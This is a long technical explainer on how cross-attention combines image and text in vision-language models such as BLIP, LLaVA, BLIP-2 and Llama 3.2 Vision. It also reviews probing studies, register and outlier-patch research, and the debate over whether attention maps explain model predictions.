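# How cross-attention combines image and text in vision-language models, and how this is studied

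## The parts of a model that answers questions about images

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text or a score. One standard use is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a question about an image. For example, given a photograph of a brown cow and the question "What colour is the cow?", the model should answer "brown". In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides vision-language models into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that lets information pass between the two.

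Designs differ most in how they combine image and text. In a model with cross-attention, the image and text stay in separate streams, and at certain layers the text vectors take in information from the image vectors. These models are convenient to study because image information can reach the text only at those layers. A researcher can record that information, or block it and see how the answer changes.

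### Tokens, hidden states and layers

These networks are transformers, which work on sequences of vectors. A tokenizer cuts the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The usual method for images, as Vo describes it, is to cut the picture into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels, list the pixel values of each square, and multiply that list by a matrix to get a vector. A transformer then refines these vectors over several layers. The output vector for each square is its patch embedding.

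A transformer layer takes in and outputs one vector per token. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. Within the layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, and then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it, so the state at the word "cow" can still encode the word itself after attention has added information about the animal in the picture.

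Self-attention updates the states of a sequence using information from one another. Cross-attention uses nearly the same arithmetic, but the information comes from the states of another sequence.

### The cross-attention formula

Let $T$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ text states, and $P$ a matrix with one row for each of $m$ patch embeddings. Three learned weight matrices turn these into queries, keys and values:

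$$Q = TW_Q, \qquad K = PW_K, \qquad V = PW_V$$

and the output is

$$\text{CrossAttn}(T,P) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector. The product $QK^{\top}$ is a table of scores with a row for every text token and a column for every patch. A score is high when the query of that token and the key of that patch point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax then turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives each text token a weighted average of the patches' value vectors. The layer adds this average, after one more matrix multiplication, to the token's hidden state.

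Suppose the image had only three patches, showing the cow's flank, some grass and the sky, and the query from the word "cow" scored 2, 1 and 0 against their keys. The softmax would turn these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the flank's value vector would get about two thirds of the weight in the sum that the word receives from the image. Because the weights don't depend on the values, a large weight on the flank doesn't show whether its value vector carries the colour, the texture, or very little.

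The patch embeddings enter the formula only as keys and values, and the formula does not update them. *ViCA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the image in such a design as read-only memory for the text. The weights for each word are spread over the image patches alone and must add up to 1, even for a word like "the", which has no obvious use for a picture of a cow. The model can still keep the image's effect on such a word small, for instance by putting the weight on patches whose values contribute almost nothing.

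A layer usually performs several of these computations in parallel. Each is called an attention head and has its own query, key and value weights. The layer combines the heads' outputs before adding them to the hidden state. Each head in each layer therefore produces its own table of attention weights. For a question of eight tokens and an image of 577 patch embeddings, each table contains 4,616 attention weights.

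Replacing $P$ with $T$ in the same formula gives self-attention. A network that generates text one token at a time also needs a causal mask, which sets the weight on later tokens to zero.

### From the cow to the word "brown" in BLIP

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a model of the same name, built at Salesforce Research. The model is old by the field's standards, but much of the causal research on cross-attention used it. Its version for visual question answering (VQA) has an unusually clean layout, with an image encoder followed by a question encoder and then an answer decoder.

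The image encoder is a vision transformer. Hugging Face's *BLIP* documentation gives its default sizes as 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, an input image of 384 by 384 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. That makes 24 patches along each side, or 576 in all. The encoder adds one token that stands for the whole image, for a total of 577 vectors. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) ran the first causal experiments on BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They worked with these 577 vectors and called all of them patch embeddings. The number of vectors depends on the image resolution. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their own VQA model on images of 480 by 480 pixels, which by the same arithmetic gives 901 vectors.

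The question encoder has 12 layers, which Palit and colleagues number from 0 to 11. It started out as BERT, a text-only transformer, and Li and colleagues inserted a cross-attention layer into every block, between the self-attention and the feed-forward network. Leaving out the normalisation steps, one block does this to the question states $T$:

$$T' = T + \text{SelfAttn}(T)$$
$$T'' = T' + \text{CrossAttn}(T', P)$$
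$$T''' = T'' + \text{FFN}(T'')$$

All 12 blocks attend to the same matrix $P$, which holds the final output of the image encoder. The vectors that represent the question change from block to block, so the queries computed from them change too.

The self-attention in this encoder runs in both directions, so the state at each word can receive information from every other word. In block 0, the state at "cow" may receive information from the patches that show the animal. In block 1, the state at "colour" may then receive that information from "cow" through self-attention, without attending to those patches. If a researcher later finds information about brownness at "colour", its location alone does not show whether it came directly from the patches or through another word.

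The configuration class in Hugging Face's library defaults to eight attention heads per text layer and twelve per image layer. A released model's settings can differ from these defaults, so it is worth checking the number of heads before studying individual ones.

### What the answer decoder can read

The answer decoder also has 12 layers, each with self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward network. Its self-attention is causal because it generates the answer from left to right. During pre-training, the decoder is trained to generate captions, so its cross-attention attends to the image's patch embeddings.

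For VQA, Li and colleagues state that the model instead encodes the image and question together first, then gives the resulting embeddings to the answer decoder. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.multimodal.blip.blip_vqa*, a reimplementation by an open-source computer vision project, passes the patch embeddings to the question encoder but not directly to the part that produces the answer. That part receives the question encoder's last hidden states, a mask that marks which question tokens are real and which are padding, and the identifiers needed to write or compare answers. Palit and colleagues' architecture diagram also shows the image reaching the decoder only through the question encoder, although their introduction says that the image and text encoders jointly condition the decoder, which could suggest two separate inputs.

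Everything the decoder gets from the image must therefore pass through the final states of the question. "What colour is the cow?" produces eight of these states, six for the words and question mark and two for the markers at the start and end. Each is a vector of 768 numbers, while the image is represented by 577 vectors of the same length. The question encoder has to pick out the image information that the question calls for, because the decoder cannot retrieve it from the image later.

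The decoder receives information about the image only through the final question states. If a researcher replaces all of these states with those from a run on a different photograph, the decoder produces exactly the answer it would have given for that photograph. Replacing only some of the states, or states at earlier layers, is a way to find where the relevant information is. The decoder's attention weights cannot produce a heat map over the picture, because they are spread over question tokens. To see which patches mattered, a researcher must examine the question encoder or trace the influence through both components.

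The decoder can either generate an answer freely, token by token, or score a fixed list of candidates. Li and colleagues used the second method for the benchmark results in their paper, ranking 3,128 candidate answers. The OpenMMLab code supports both methods. The choice affects how to interpret a measurement, because a change in the probability of "brown" over the whole vocabulary is a different quantity from a change in its rank among a few thousand candidates. The best version of BLIP with the smaller image encoder scored 78.25 on the development test set of VQA 2.0, a standard collection of questions about photographs.

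The cross-attention weights were pre-trained before the model learned to answer questions. Li and colleagues pre-trained one text network in three roles: as a plain text encoder, as an encoder that judges whether a text matches an image, and as a decoder that writes captions. The matching encoder and the caption decoder shared all their weights except those of the self-attention layers. This sharing cut the model from 361 million to 252 million parameters without reducing its accuracy at matching captions to images. It ranked the right caption first for 78.4% of images, against 78.3% without sharing. When they shared the self-attention layers as well, the figure fell to 77.3%. Drawing information from an image thus seems to require similar processing whether the text is given or still to be written, while relating words to one another seems to require different processing in the two cases.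 Fine-tuning for VQA then trained the decoder's cross-attention to attend to question states instead of image patches.

### Other ways to join image and text

Whereas BLIP's cross-attention runs one way, ViLBERT and LXMERT, both from 2019, use co-attention, which runs in both directions. The text states supply queries to the image's keys and values, and the image states supply queries to the text's keys and values, so both streams change. The image states in these two models stand for regions that an object detector has picked out, a common front end in early systems according to Vo, so they correspond to candidate objects rather than grid squares. Co-attention makes attribution harder than in BLIP because the image states already contain some of the question after the first exchange, and a text state that reads from them a layer later gets a mixture of image and question information.

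Flamingo, which DeepMind published in 2022, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision insert cross-attention layers into a large language model. The model processes text as usual, but at the inserted layers the text states also attend to the image, and a learned gate scales how much each of these layers adds. The same network processes the question and writes the answer, without a separate question encoder, and it can keep attending to the image as it writes. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision holds between 1,601 and 6,404 image tokens, depending on the resolution. The model stores the keys and values of these tokens once and reuses them for every word of the answer. Up to a certain length of text, they take more memory than the keys and values of the text.

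BLIP-2 places a small transformer, the Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former starts from a fixed set of learned vectors, also called queries, though they are different from the queries inside attention. These vectors take in information from the patch embeddings through cross-attention, and the language model receives the result. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes giving the question to both the language model, which stays frozen throughout, and the Q-Former during VQA training. In the Q-Former, the learned vectors interact with the question through self-attention, which can direct their cross-attention to the relevant image regions. Because the learned vectors perform the cross-attention, a cross-attention map from BLIP-2 has one row per learned vector and no rows for words such as "cow".

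LLaVA has no cross-attention layers. A small network projects the patch embeddings into the language model's vector space, and the model treats them as tokens placed before the text. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 of these image tokens. Ordinary self-attention runs over the combined sequence. Liu and colleagues split the resulting attention table into blocks according to which kind of token attends to which. The causal mask stops image tokens from attending to the text after them, so the remaining blocks cover image tokens attending to image tokens, text tokens attending to image tokens, and text tokens attending to text tokens.

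The block in which text attends to the image works like cross-attention, except that the softmax covers different tokens. In LLaVA, a word's attention weights add up to 1 over image and text together, so a word can put nearly all its weight on other words. In BLIP's cross-attention, the weights add up to 1 over the image alone. Comparisons of how much attention the two kinds of model give to the image therefore need care.

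| Design | Examples | Where text reads the image | Do image states change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way cross-attention in a question encoder | BLIP (VQA version) | In all 12 layers of the question encoder; never in the answer decoder | No |
| Two-way co-attention | ViLBERT, LXMERT | In the co-attention layers | Yes, and they take in text |
| Cross-attention layers inside a language model | Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision | In the inserted layers | No |
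| Q-Former | BLIP-2 | Indirectly: learned vectors read the image, and text reads those vectors in the language model | The patch embeddings do not; the vectors made from them do |
| Image tokens in the text sequence | LLaVA | In every self-attention layer | Yes, by reading from one another |
| Sparse cross-attention | ViCA | In a few selected layers | No |
| Cross-attention with some self-attention | VISion On Request | In a subset of layers, spread evenly | Only in the self-attention layers |

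### What current models use

Liu and colleagues (2026) report that recent models have mostly converged on the LLaVA approach, in which self-attention processes a single sequence, and they cite models from 2023 to 2025. They argue that developers moved away from the older two-stream designs because those needed more custom engineering and limited how deeply image and text information could mix. The evidence for this convergence can only come from models with published architectures, and developers of the leading commercial systems often do not publish theirs. Among open models, Llama 3.2 Vision is a well-known later example that uses cross-attention.

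Processing image and text tokens as a single sequence takes more compute than using cross-attention. Self-attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the combined length, $(N_t + N_v)^2$ for $N_t$ text tokens and $N_v$ image tokens. In cross-attention, it grows with the product $N_t N_v$. With 576 image tokens and a prompt of 50 text tokens, self-attention over the whole sequence involves about 392,000 pairs before masking, while cross-attention to the image plus self-attention among the text tokens involves about 31,000. Image tokens in a LLaVA-style model also pass through the feed-forward network of every layer, while image features used only through cross-attention do not. The gap widens at higher resolutions.

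This has brought cross-attention back, now as a way to reduce the computation that existing models need. In ViCA, Liu and colleagues took LLaVA-1.5 models and removed all processing of the image tokens inside the language model. The image tokens keep their values after projection, and the text tokens attend to them in a few layers. After retraining, the models kept 98% of the original accuracy with 4% of the computation on the image side, and processed a single prompt more than 3.5 times faster. ViCA is a hybrid because, in the layers where text attends to the image, the keys and values come from both the image and the text, which keeps LLaVA's shared softmax.

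In *VISion On Request*, Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues (2026) built a model in which most layers process only text and some evenly spaced layers add cross-attention to the image. With cross-attention alone, the model did well on tasks that need a rough understanding of the picture but struggled where fine detail mattered. They attribute this to the fact that cross-attention passes image information to the text without improving the image states themselves. They measured how much those states change from layer to layer in LLaVA-OneVision, an ordinary self-attention model. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the states stayed nearly the same throughout (similarity above 0.9, where 1 means no change). On DocVQA, which requires reading scanned documents, the similarity fell to 0.6. They therefore put back a few full self-attention layers, which do change the image states, and trained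 a small network to choose how many of these layers to run for each input.

The difference in benchmarks helps reconcile the two results. The nine behind ViCA's 98% include ScienceQA, GQA and POPE, which Bulat and colleagues class as easy because models do well on them even with the image removed from many layers. The nine do not include DocVQA, ChartQA, InfoVQA or OCRBench, which test documents, charts and printed text and which they class as hard. A frozen set of patch embeddings is probably enough to answer a question about the colour of a cow, but the evidence from *VISion On Request* suggests that it is often not enough to read a number from a dense table.

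## What the image encoder passes on

### How a patch takes in its surroundings

BLIP's question encoder never receives the pixels of an image, only the patch embeddings that the image encoder makes from them. At the start, each embedding depends on a single square. To the product of the square's pixel values $x_i$ and the learned matrix $E$, the encoder adds a learned vector $p_i$ for the square's place in the grid:

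$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

Without $p_i$, a picture and a shuffled copy of its squares would give the encoder the same set of vectors.

Self-attention then mixes the vectors. The image encoder has no causal mask, so every patch can take in information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. In the photograph of the brown cow, the vector for a patch on the flank at first encodes little more than brown pixels. Some layers later, it may also encode that the brown belongs to an animal standing in a field.

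Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, give an idea of how far this mixing goes. They worked mainly with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions. They took one ordinary patch embedding at random from each image and trained a simple classifier to predict the image's category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was right for 65.8% of images, compared with 86.0% when it used the token that stands for the whole image. A patch 14 pixels wide could hardly support that accuracy by itself, so its embedding must contain information from elsewhere in the image.

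If a researcher deletes the embeddings of the patches that show the cow, the embeddings of the surrounding grass may still encode the animal and its colour. Painting over the cow before the encoder runs removes that information from the grass embeddings too.

In some designs, the language model can do part of the work of combining information across image patches. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, selectively removed self-attention in three models built on CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions. They found that the language model could largely compensate when the patch embeddings carried less context. In LLaVA-style models, the image tokens also attend to one another inside the language model, which Kim, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal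 LLMs*, found to matter for accuracy. In BLIP, patches can exchange information with one another only inside the image encoder.

### Outlier patches and registers

A few patch embeddings lose much of the information about their own square of the image. Darcet and colleagues found them after DINOv2 did badly with LOST, a method for locating objects in images without labels, although its predecessor DINO had worked well with LOST. DINOv2's attention maps had bright specks in empty parts of the background, and the output vectors there were unusually long. Most patch embeddings had a length (norm) between 0 and 100, while 2.37% exceeded 150, with a clear gap between the two groups.

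These outlier patches appeared around layer 15 of the 40-layer model, and only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, the three largest had them. The outliers tended to be patches that looked much like their neighbours, as in a stretch of sky. The researchers also found outliers in DeiT-III, which was trained on labelled images, and in OpenCLIP, which was trained on images with captions. They did not test BLIP, but OpenCLIP had outliers even at the "base" size, the size of BLIP's default encoder, so it makes sense to check BLIP for them before interpreting its attention.

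Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on outlier patches and on ordinary ones to find out what the outliers store. The linear models identified a patch's exact position in the grid 41.7% of the time from ordinary patches and 22.8% of the time from outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were far better for classifying the whole image when the categories were similar. On bird species, one outlier patch gave 84.9% accuracy and one ordinary patch 18.6%. On car models, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. The researchers propose that the encoder learns which patches are redundant and reuses their vectors to store and process information about the whole image.

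If so, giving the encoder spare vectors should make the outliers unnecessary. Darcet and colleagues added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input sequence. Registers start out the same for every image, take part in self-attention like any other token, and are discarded at the end. When they retrained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with registers, the outliers disappeared from all three. One register was enough to remove the visible specks from the attention maps, but they used four in their main experiments. The object discovery score on the VOC 2007 photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

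*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to imitate registers in a finished model without retraining it, by finding the neurons that create the long vectors and editing their activations while the model runs. Papers also define outliers differently. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, counts the longest 2% of vectors in each model. That rule labels some tokens as outliers in every model, whether or not their lengths form a separate group, so its counts aren't comparable with those from a fixed cutoff.

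Outlier patches make cross-attention hard to interpret because they attract so much attention. Suppose the word "cow" puts 40% of its weight on one patch of sky. A heat map would suggest that the model was using information about the sky, but the vector at that position may hold a summary of the whole scene, including the cow. Alternatively, the patch's value vector may add almost nothing to the output, so the weight has little effect. Either way, only 60% is left for all the other patches, which look less important than they would without the outlier. Researchers can check for this by computing the length of each patch embedding and marking the outliers on the heat map. Attention heads can differ in how much weight they put on these patches.

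### Finding where the information was lost

If BLIP calls the brown cow white, the colour may be missing from the patch embeddings, or it may be there but the later parts of the model failed to use it. The wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

In an influential early study, *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) attributed models' errors on visual questions to the image encoder. They collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes almost identically, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images. People averaged 95.7%, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers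 also sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting. Across these patterns, CLIP's own scores correlated at more than 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an instruction-tuned successor to BLIP-2.

That correlation is based on nine data points, and the pairs were chosen because CLIP has difficulty with them, so they don't show how common encoder failures are among ordinary questions. High similarity also doesn't prove that the difference is missing. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a later network may be able to use that difference.

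A more direct test is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. For cow colours, a researcher would run many labelled photographs through the frozen encoder, train the probe to predict the colour from the output, and test it on new photographs. If the probe succeeds on questions that the full model gets wrong, the encoder preserved the information and it was lost later in the model.

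Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, applied this idea to four encoders, each joined to the same language model by a connecting network. They trained only the connecting network. They used six tasks that depend on vision more than on knowledge. In three of them, the model sees a reference point in one image and must pick the matching point in another from four options, A to D. To read the answer directly from the encoder, the researchers compared the patch embedding at the reference point with those at the four options and chose the most similar, which required no training. Of the six tasks, only judging depth needed a trained component to read the answer from the encoder.

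With DINOv2 as the encoder, the direct reading matched points between two views of the same scene with 81.9% accuracy, while the full model scored 17.0%, which is below chance. On judging which of two objects was closer, the direct reading scored 88.7% and the full model 65.3%. The direct reading was also more accurate with CLIP, though the gaps were smaller on most tasks. It scored 53.2% against the full model's 18.1% for matching points, and 38.4% against 29.7% for matching corresponding parts of two different animals or objects. Averaged over the four encoders, the gap ranged from about 15 percentage points for corresponding parts to 45 for matching points.

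The comparison somewhat favors the encoder, because the direct reading starts from the exact location of each point, whereas the full model has to find the lettered dots in the picture and interpret the instruction. Two further tests make it unlikely that this advantage explains the whole gap. Training a short prefix to the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connecting network or the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters, fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

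They also repeated the direct readings inside the language model and found no significant loss through most of its layers. But according to *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), the information needed to outline objects builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used standard linear probes to test a wider range of abilities. The researchers placed one probe on the encoder's output and another after the connector, the part that converts image vectors for the language model. In InstructBLIP the connector is a Q-Former, and in LLaVA-1.5 it is a small network that handles each patch separately. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that a probe was not just memorising its training examples.

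| Task | Model | Probe on encoder | Probe after connector | Model's written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (Pascal VOC) | InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 98.6% | 70.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 92.6% | 12.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Counting one to four objects | InstructBLIP | 96.6% | 95.6% | 82.0% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
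| Above, below, left or right | InstructBLIP | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |
| | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, nearly all the loss occurs after the connector. Chandhok and colleagues suspect the training data, because only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds, while the probe trains on labelled examples of the breeds in the test. A larger language model helped but didn't close the gap. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5's successor, named 49.4% of the breeds, while the probe after its connector identified 86.9%.

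The lack of a suitable word may be part of the problem. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes find enough information about both. Teaching the models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. The paper proposes that the models turn what they see into labels and then compare the labels instead of the visual details.

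### How the Q-Former condenses an image

BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP put a far narrower passage between the encoder and the language model than LLaVA does. The Q-Former's $M$ learned vectors, the rows of a matrix $Z$, start out the same for every image. They exchange information through self-attention and draw on the patch embeddings $P$ through cross-attention:

$$Z' = Z + \text{CrossAttn}(Z, P)$$

After several rounds of this, a final projection converts the $M$ vectors to the language model's input size. The language model doesn't receive the patch embeddings, so it has no access to image details missing from the $M$ vectors.

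In *DeCo*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a Q-Former that reduces 576 patches to 64 vectors. They made relevance maps, which use attention weights and gradients to estimate how much each patch contributed to an output. They computed one map from the words to the 64 vectors and another from those vectors to the patches, then multiplied the two to link words to patches. Different vectors responded to different things, such as a zebra, the texture of its coat or the grass behind it, but several were near duplicates. In a photograph of several remote controls, none of the vectors captured the purple and red buttons that distinguished one remote, and the words of the description were linked to the wrong patches. An otherwise identical model with a linear connector, which passes on all 576 patches, linked the words to the right remote.

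These maps come from a handful of example images, but the benchmark results are broader evidence. Yao and colleagues replaced the Q-Former with plain averaging over neighbouring patches, which also produces 64 vectors but keeps them in an 8 by 8 grid. Averaging gained 7.1% on tasks about where something is, 2.9% on open-ended visual questions and 0.9% on general benchmarks over connectors that compress the image through learned queries. The larger gain on location tasks is consistent with the design, since the Q-Former's vectors have no fixed place in the picture. But part of the advantage may come from training, since averaging has no parameters to learn and Yao and colleagues point out that learned connectors are harder to train.

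The probes of Chandhok and colleagues gave more favourable results. In BLIP-2, a probe identified bird species with 92.0% accuracy before the Q-Former and 93.2% after it. For counting, accuracy was 96.6% before and 95.3% after. The two sets of results are compatible if the Q-Former reliably keeps enough detail about a photograph's main subject to identify its species, but loses small features that distinguish one of several similar objects from the others.

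Chandhok and colleagues also credit the Q-Former with making image information more robust to noise and blur, but most of the difference between InstructBLIP, which uses one, and LLaVA-1.5 was already present in the encoders' output. With such corruption, the probes on the encoders lost 2.7 points in InstructBLIP and 6.0 in LLaVA-1.5, and the probes after the connectors lost 2.7 and 6.5.

### What a probe can and cannot show

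In the table's last row, LLaVA-1.5 stated the position of objects correctly 63.0% of the time, while a probe on its encoder reached only 50.2%. The encoder must have passed on more about position than the probe detected, because the language model gets information about the picture only from the encoder's output, and a text-only language model scored 25.6% on the same task, about what guessing would give. Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of it. But they averaged all the patch embeddings before training the probe, which discards their arrangement in the grid and probably explains the lower score. The probe's result shows only that this kind of classifier could not find the missing information in the averaged embeddings.

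A successful probe can also be misleading. The classifier may rely on a correlated cue, such as predicting "red" because the object is a fire engine. Even when the encoder represents the colour itself, the model may never use it.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to allow for both kinds of error. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material and shape of objects in natural photographs, then probed the image tokens inside the language model for evidence of both the object and the correct attribute. These tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it, so what they encode doesn't depend on the question. The probe found evidence of both for 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's.

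To see how low the true share $\mu$ could be, consider the errors in which the evidence really was missing, a share of $1-\mu$. Suppose that the probe correctly finds nothing in a fraction $s$ of them. Its overall rate of finding nothing is then at least $(1-\mu)s$, so

$$\mu \geq 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing found})}{s}$$

Because $s$ cannot be observed directly, Veikherman and colleagues estimated it by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the probe then found nothing. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bounds hold only if the probe is at least as good at recognising missing evidence as it is at rejecting noisy images. This condition could fail for the fire engine. In a clear picture, the presence of the vehicle could lead the probe to report colour evidence that is missing, but noise removes this cue by hiding the vehicle as well as its colour.

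Showing that a model can use the information requires an intervention. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the text to the image tokens inside the object's outline. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence, and 12% of the other errors. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also report higher accuracy in several model families after highlighting the relevant image regions while the model runs. Both results support the view that models fail to use evidence that they could use, although about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained in the first experiment.

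## What cross-attention maps show

### From attention weights to a heat map

A cross-attention map shows one row of an attention table as an image. For example, a researcher might give BLIP a 384 by 384 image and the question "What colour is the cow?", then pick a layer, a head and a word, such as "cow". The row for that word contains 577 weights, one for each of the 576 image patches and one for a token that stands for the whole image. The researcher leaves out the whole-image weight, arranges the others in the 24 by 24 grid of patches, enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colour.

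A map of the attention on image patches leaves out the weight on the whole-image token, which can be large. If 90% of the weight for "cow" is on that token, only 10% remains for the patches. Plotting software often rescales the colours so that the largest value in the map is the brightest, which makes the map look the same as if all the weight were on the patches.

With eight heads, 12 layers and eight question tokens, one question produces 768 of these maps, so researchers usually average them. If one head puts most of its weight on the flank and another on the sky, the average shows moderate weight on both, which matches neither head. The average also counts every head equally, including heads that add little to the output. Averaging over layers also mixes different queries, because the state at "cow" changes from layer to layer.

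Averaging can also remove noise. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) compares cross-attention with saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. In an English speech recogniser, most single heads correlated weakly with the saliency maps. Averaging the heads within a layer raised the correlation substantially, and the highest correlation reported was 0.588. Layer 6 agreed best with the saliency maps, ahead of layer 5 and the average over all layers.

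### A large weight on a small vector

Each weight multiplies a vector, and the map leaves the vector out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write what an attention layer adds to the state of word $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j)$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ puts on patch $j$ in head $h$, and $f^h(x_j)$ is the patch's value vector after the head's share of the final matrix multiplication. They propose measuring the length of $\alpha f(x)$ instead of $\alpha$ alone.

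Suppose that a layer has two heads, the image has three patches, and the vectors have only two numbers each. For the word "cow", the layer might compute the following:

| Patch | Head 1: weight | Head 1: vector | Head 2: weight | Head 2: vector | Average weight | Total added to "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.2 | (4, 0) | 0.3 | (2, 0) | 0.25 | (1.4, 0) |
| Grass | 0.1 | (0, 3) | 0.6 | (0, −0.4) | 0.35 | (0, 0.06) |
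| Sky | 0.7 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.40 | (0.08, 0) |

The sky is brightest in both the map for head 1 and the average of the two heads, but its vector is close to zero, so a weight of 0.7 adds only 0.07. Nearly everything the word receives comes from the flank, which has the lowest average weight. For the grass, each head adds a noticeable amount, but the two amounts, 0.3 and −0.24, almost cancel.

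Kobayashi and colleagues found the same combination of large weights and short vectors in BERT, the text model used to initialize BLIP's question encoder. When they ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages, heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's vectors were short. The marker's weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69. This fits an earlier suggestion that a head puts its weight on the marker when there is no useful information to gather.

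They also tested cross-attention in a model that translates German into English. They matched each word to the source word with the largest weight, or with the longest vector $\alpha f(x)$, and compared the pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using vector lengths. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. Weights from a well-chosen layer are informative, though less so than vector lengths, but most layers align words badly by either measure.

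The label on a row can also mislead. In the translation model's early layers, the row for a word pointed to the source of that word, but in later layers it pointed to the source of the next word, which the model was about to write. Llama 3.2 Vision also writes from left to right, so a map labelled "the" could likewise concern the cow. BLIP's question encoder, however, receives the whole question at once and doesn't have to predict the next word.

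The length of $\alpha f(x)$ measures how much a patch adds to a word's state in one layer. Later layers may amplify that addition, cancel it or leave it unused, so we can't tell from the length alone how much the patch affected the answer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both papers study text models older than transformers, mainly LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word. The LSTMs in these papers have a single attention layer before the output.

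Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate poorly with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of leaving the word out, although those two agree well with each other. They also took trained models and searched, one text at a time, for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They reasoned that if two contradictory maps lead to the same prediction, neither can be the explanation.

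Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlations but dispute Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. They point out that a trained model computes its weights from its input, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network and set them freely. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number and was likely to succeed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a set of weights can be one explanation among several.

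"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes other tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One test compares learned attention with a model whose attention weights are all equal. In classifying news articles as world or business, the equal-weight model scored 0.960 and the learned-attention model 0.964, where 1 is perfect, so the learned weights can explain almost nothing about performance on that task. In finding diabetes diagnoses in hospital records, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This produced models with different attention and similar predictions, but their attention could not differ as much as in the earlier search, which changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the predictions.

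Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights scored 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the imitator's weights 0.700. The original weights had captured some information about which words matter that the alternatives mostly lacked. The exception among the four datasets was one on types of anaemia, where the original weights scored 0.931 and the imitator's 0.932.

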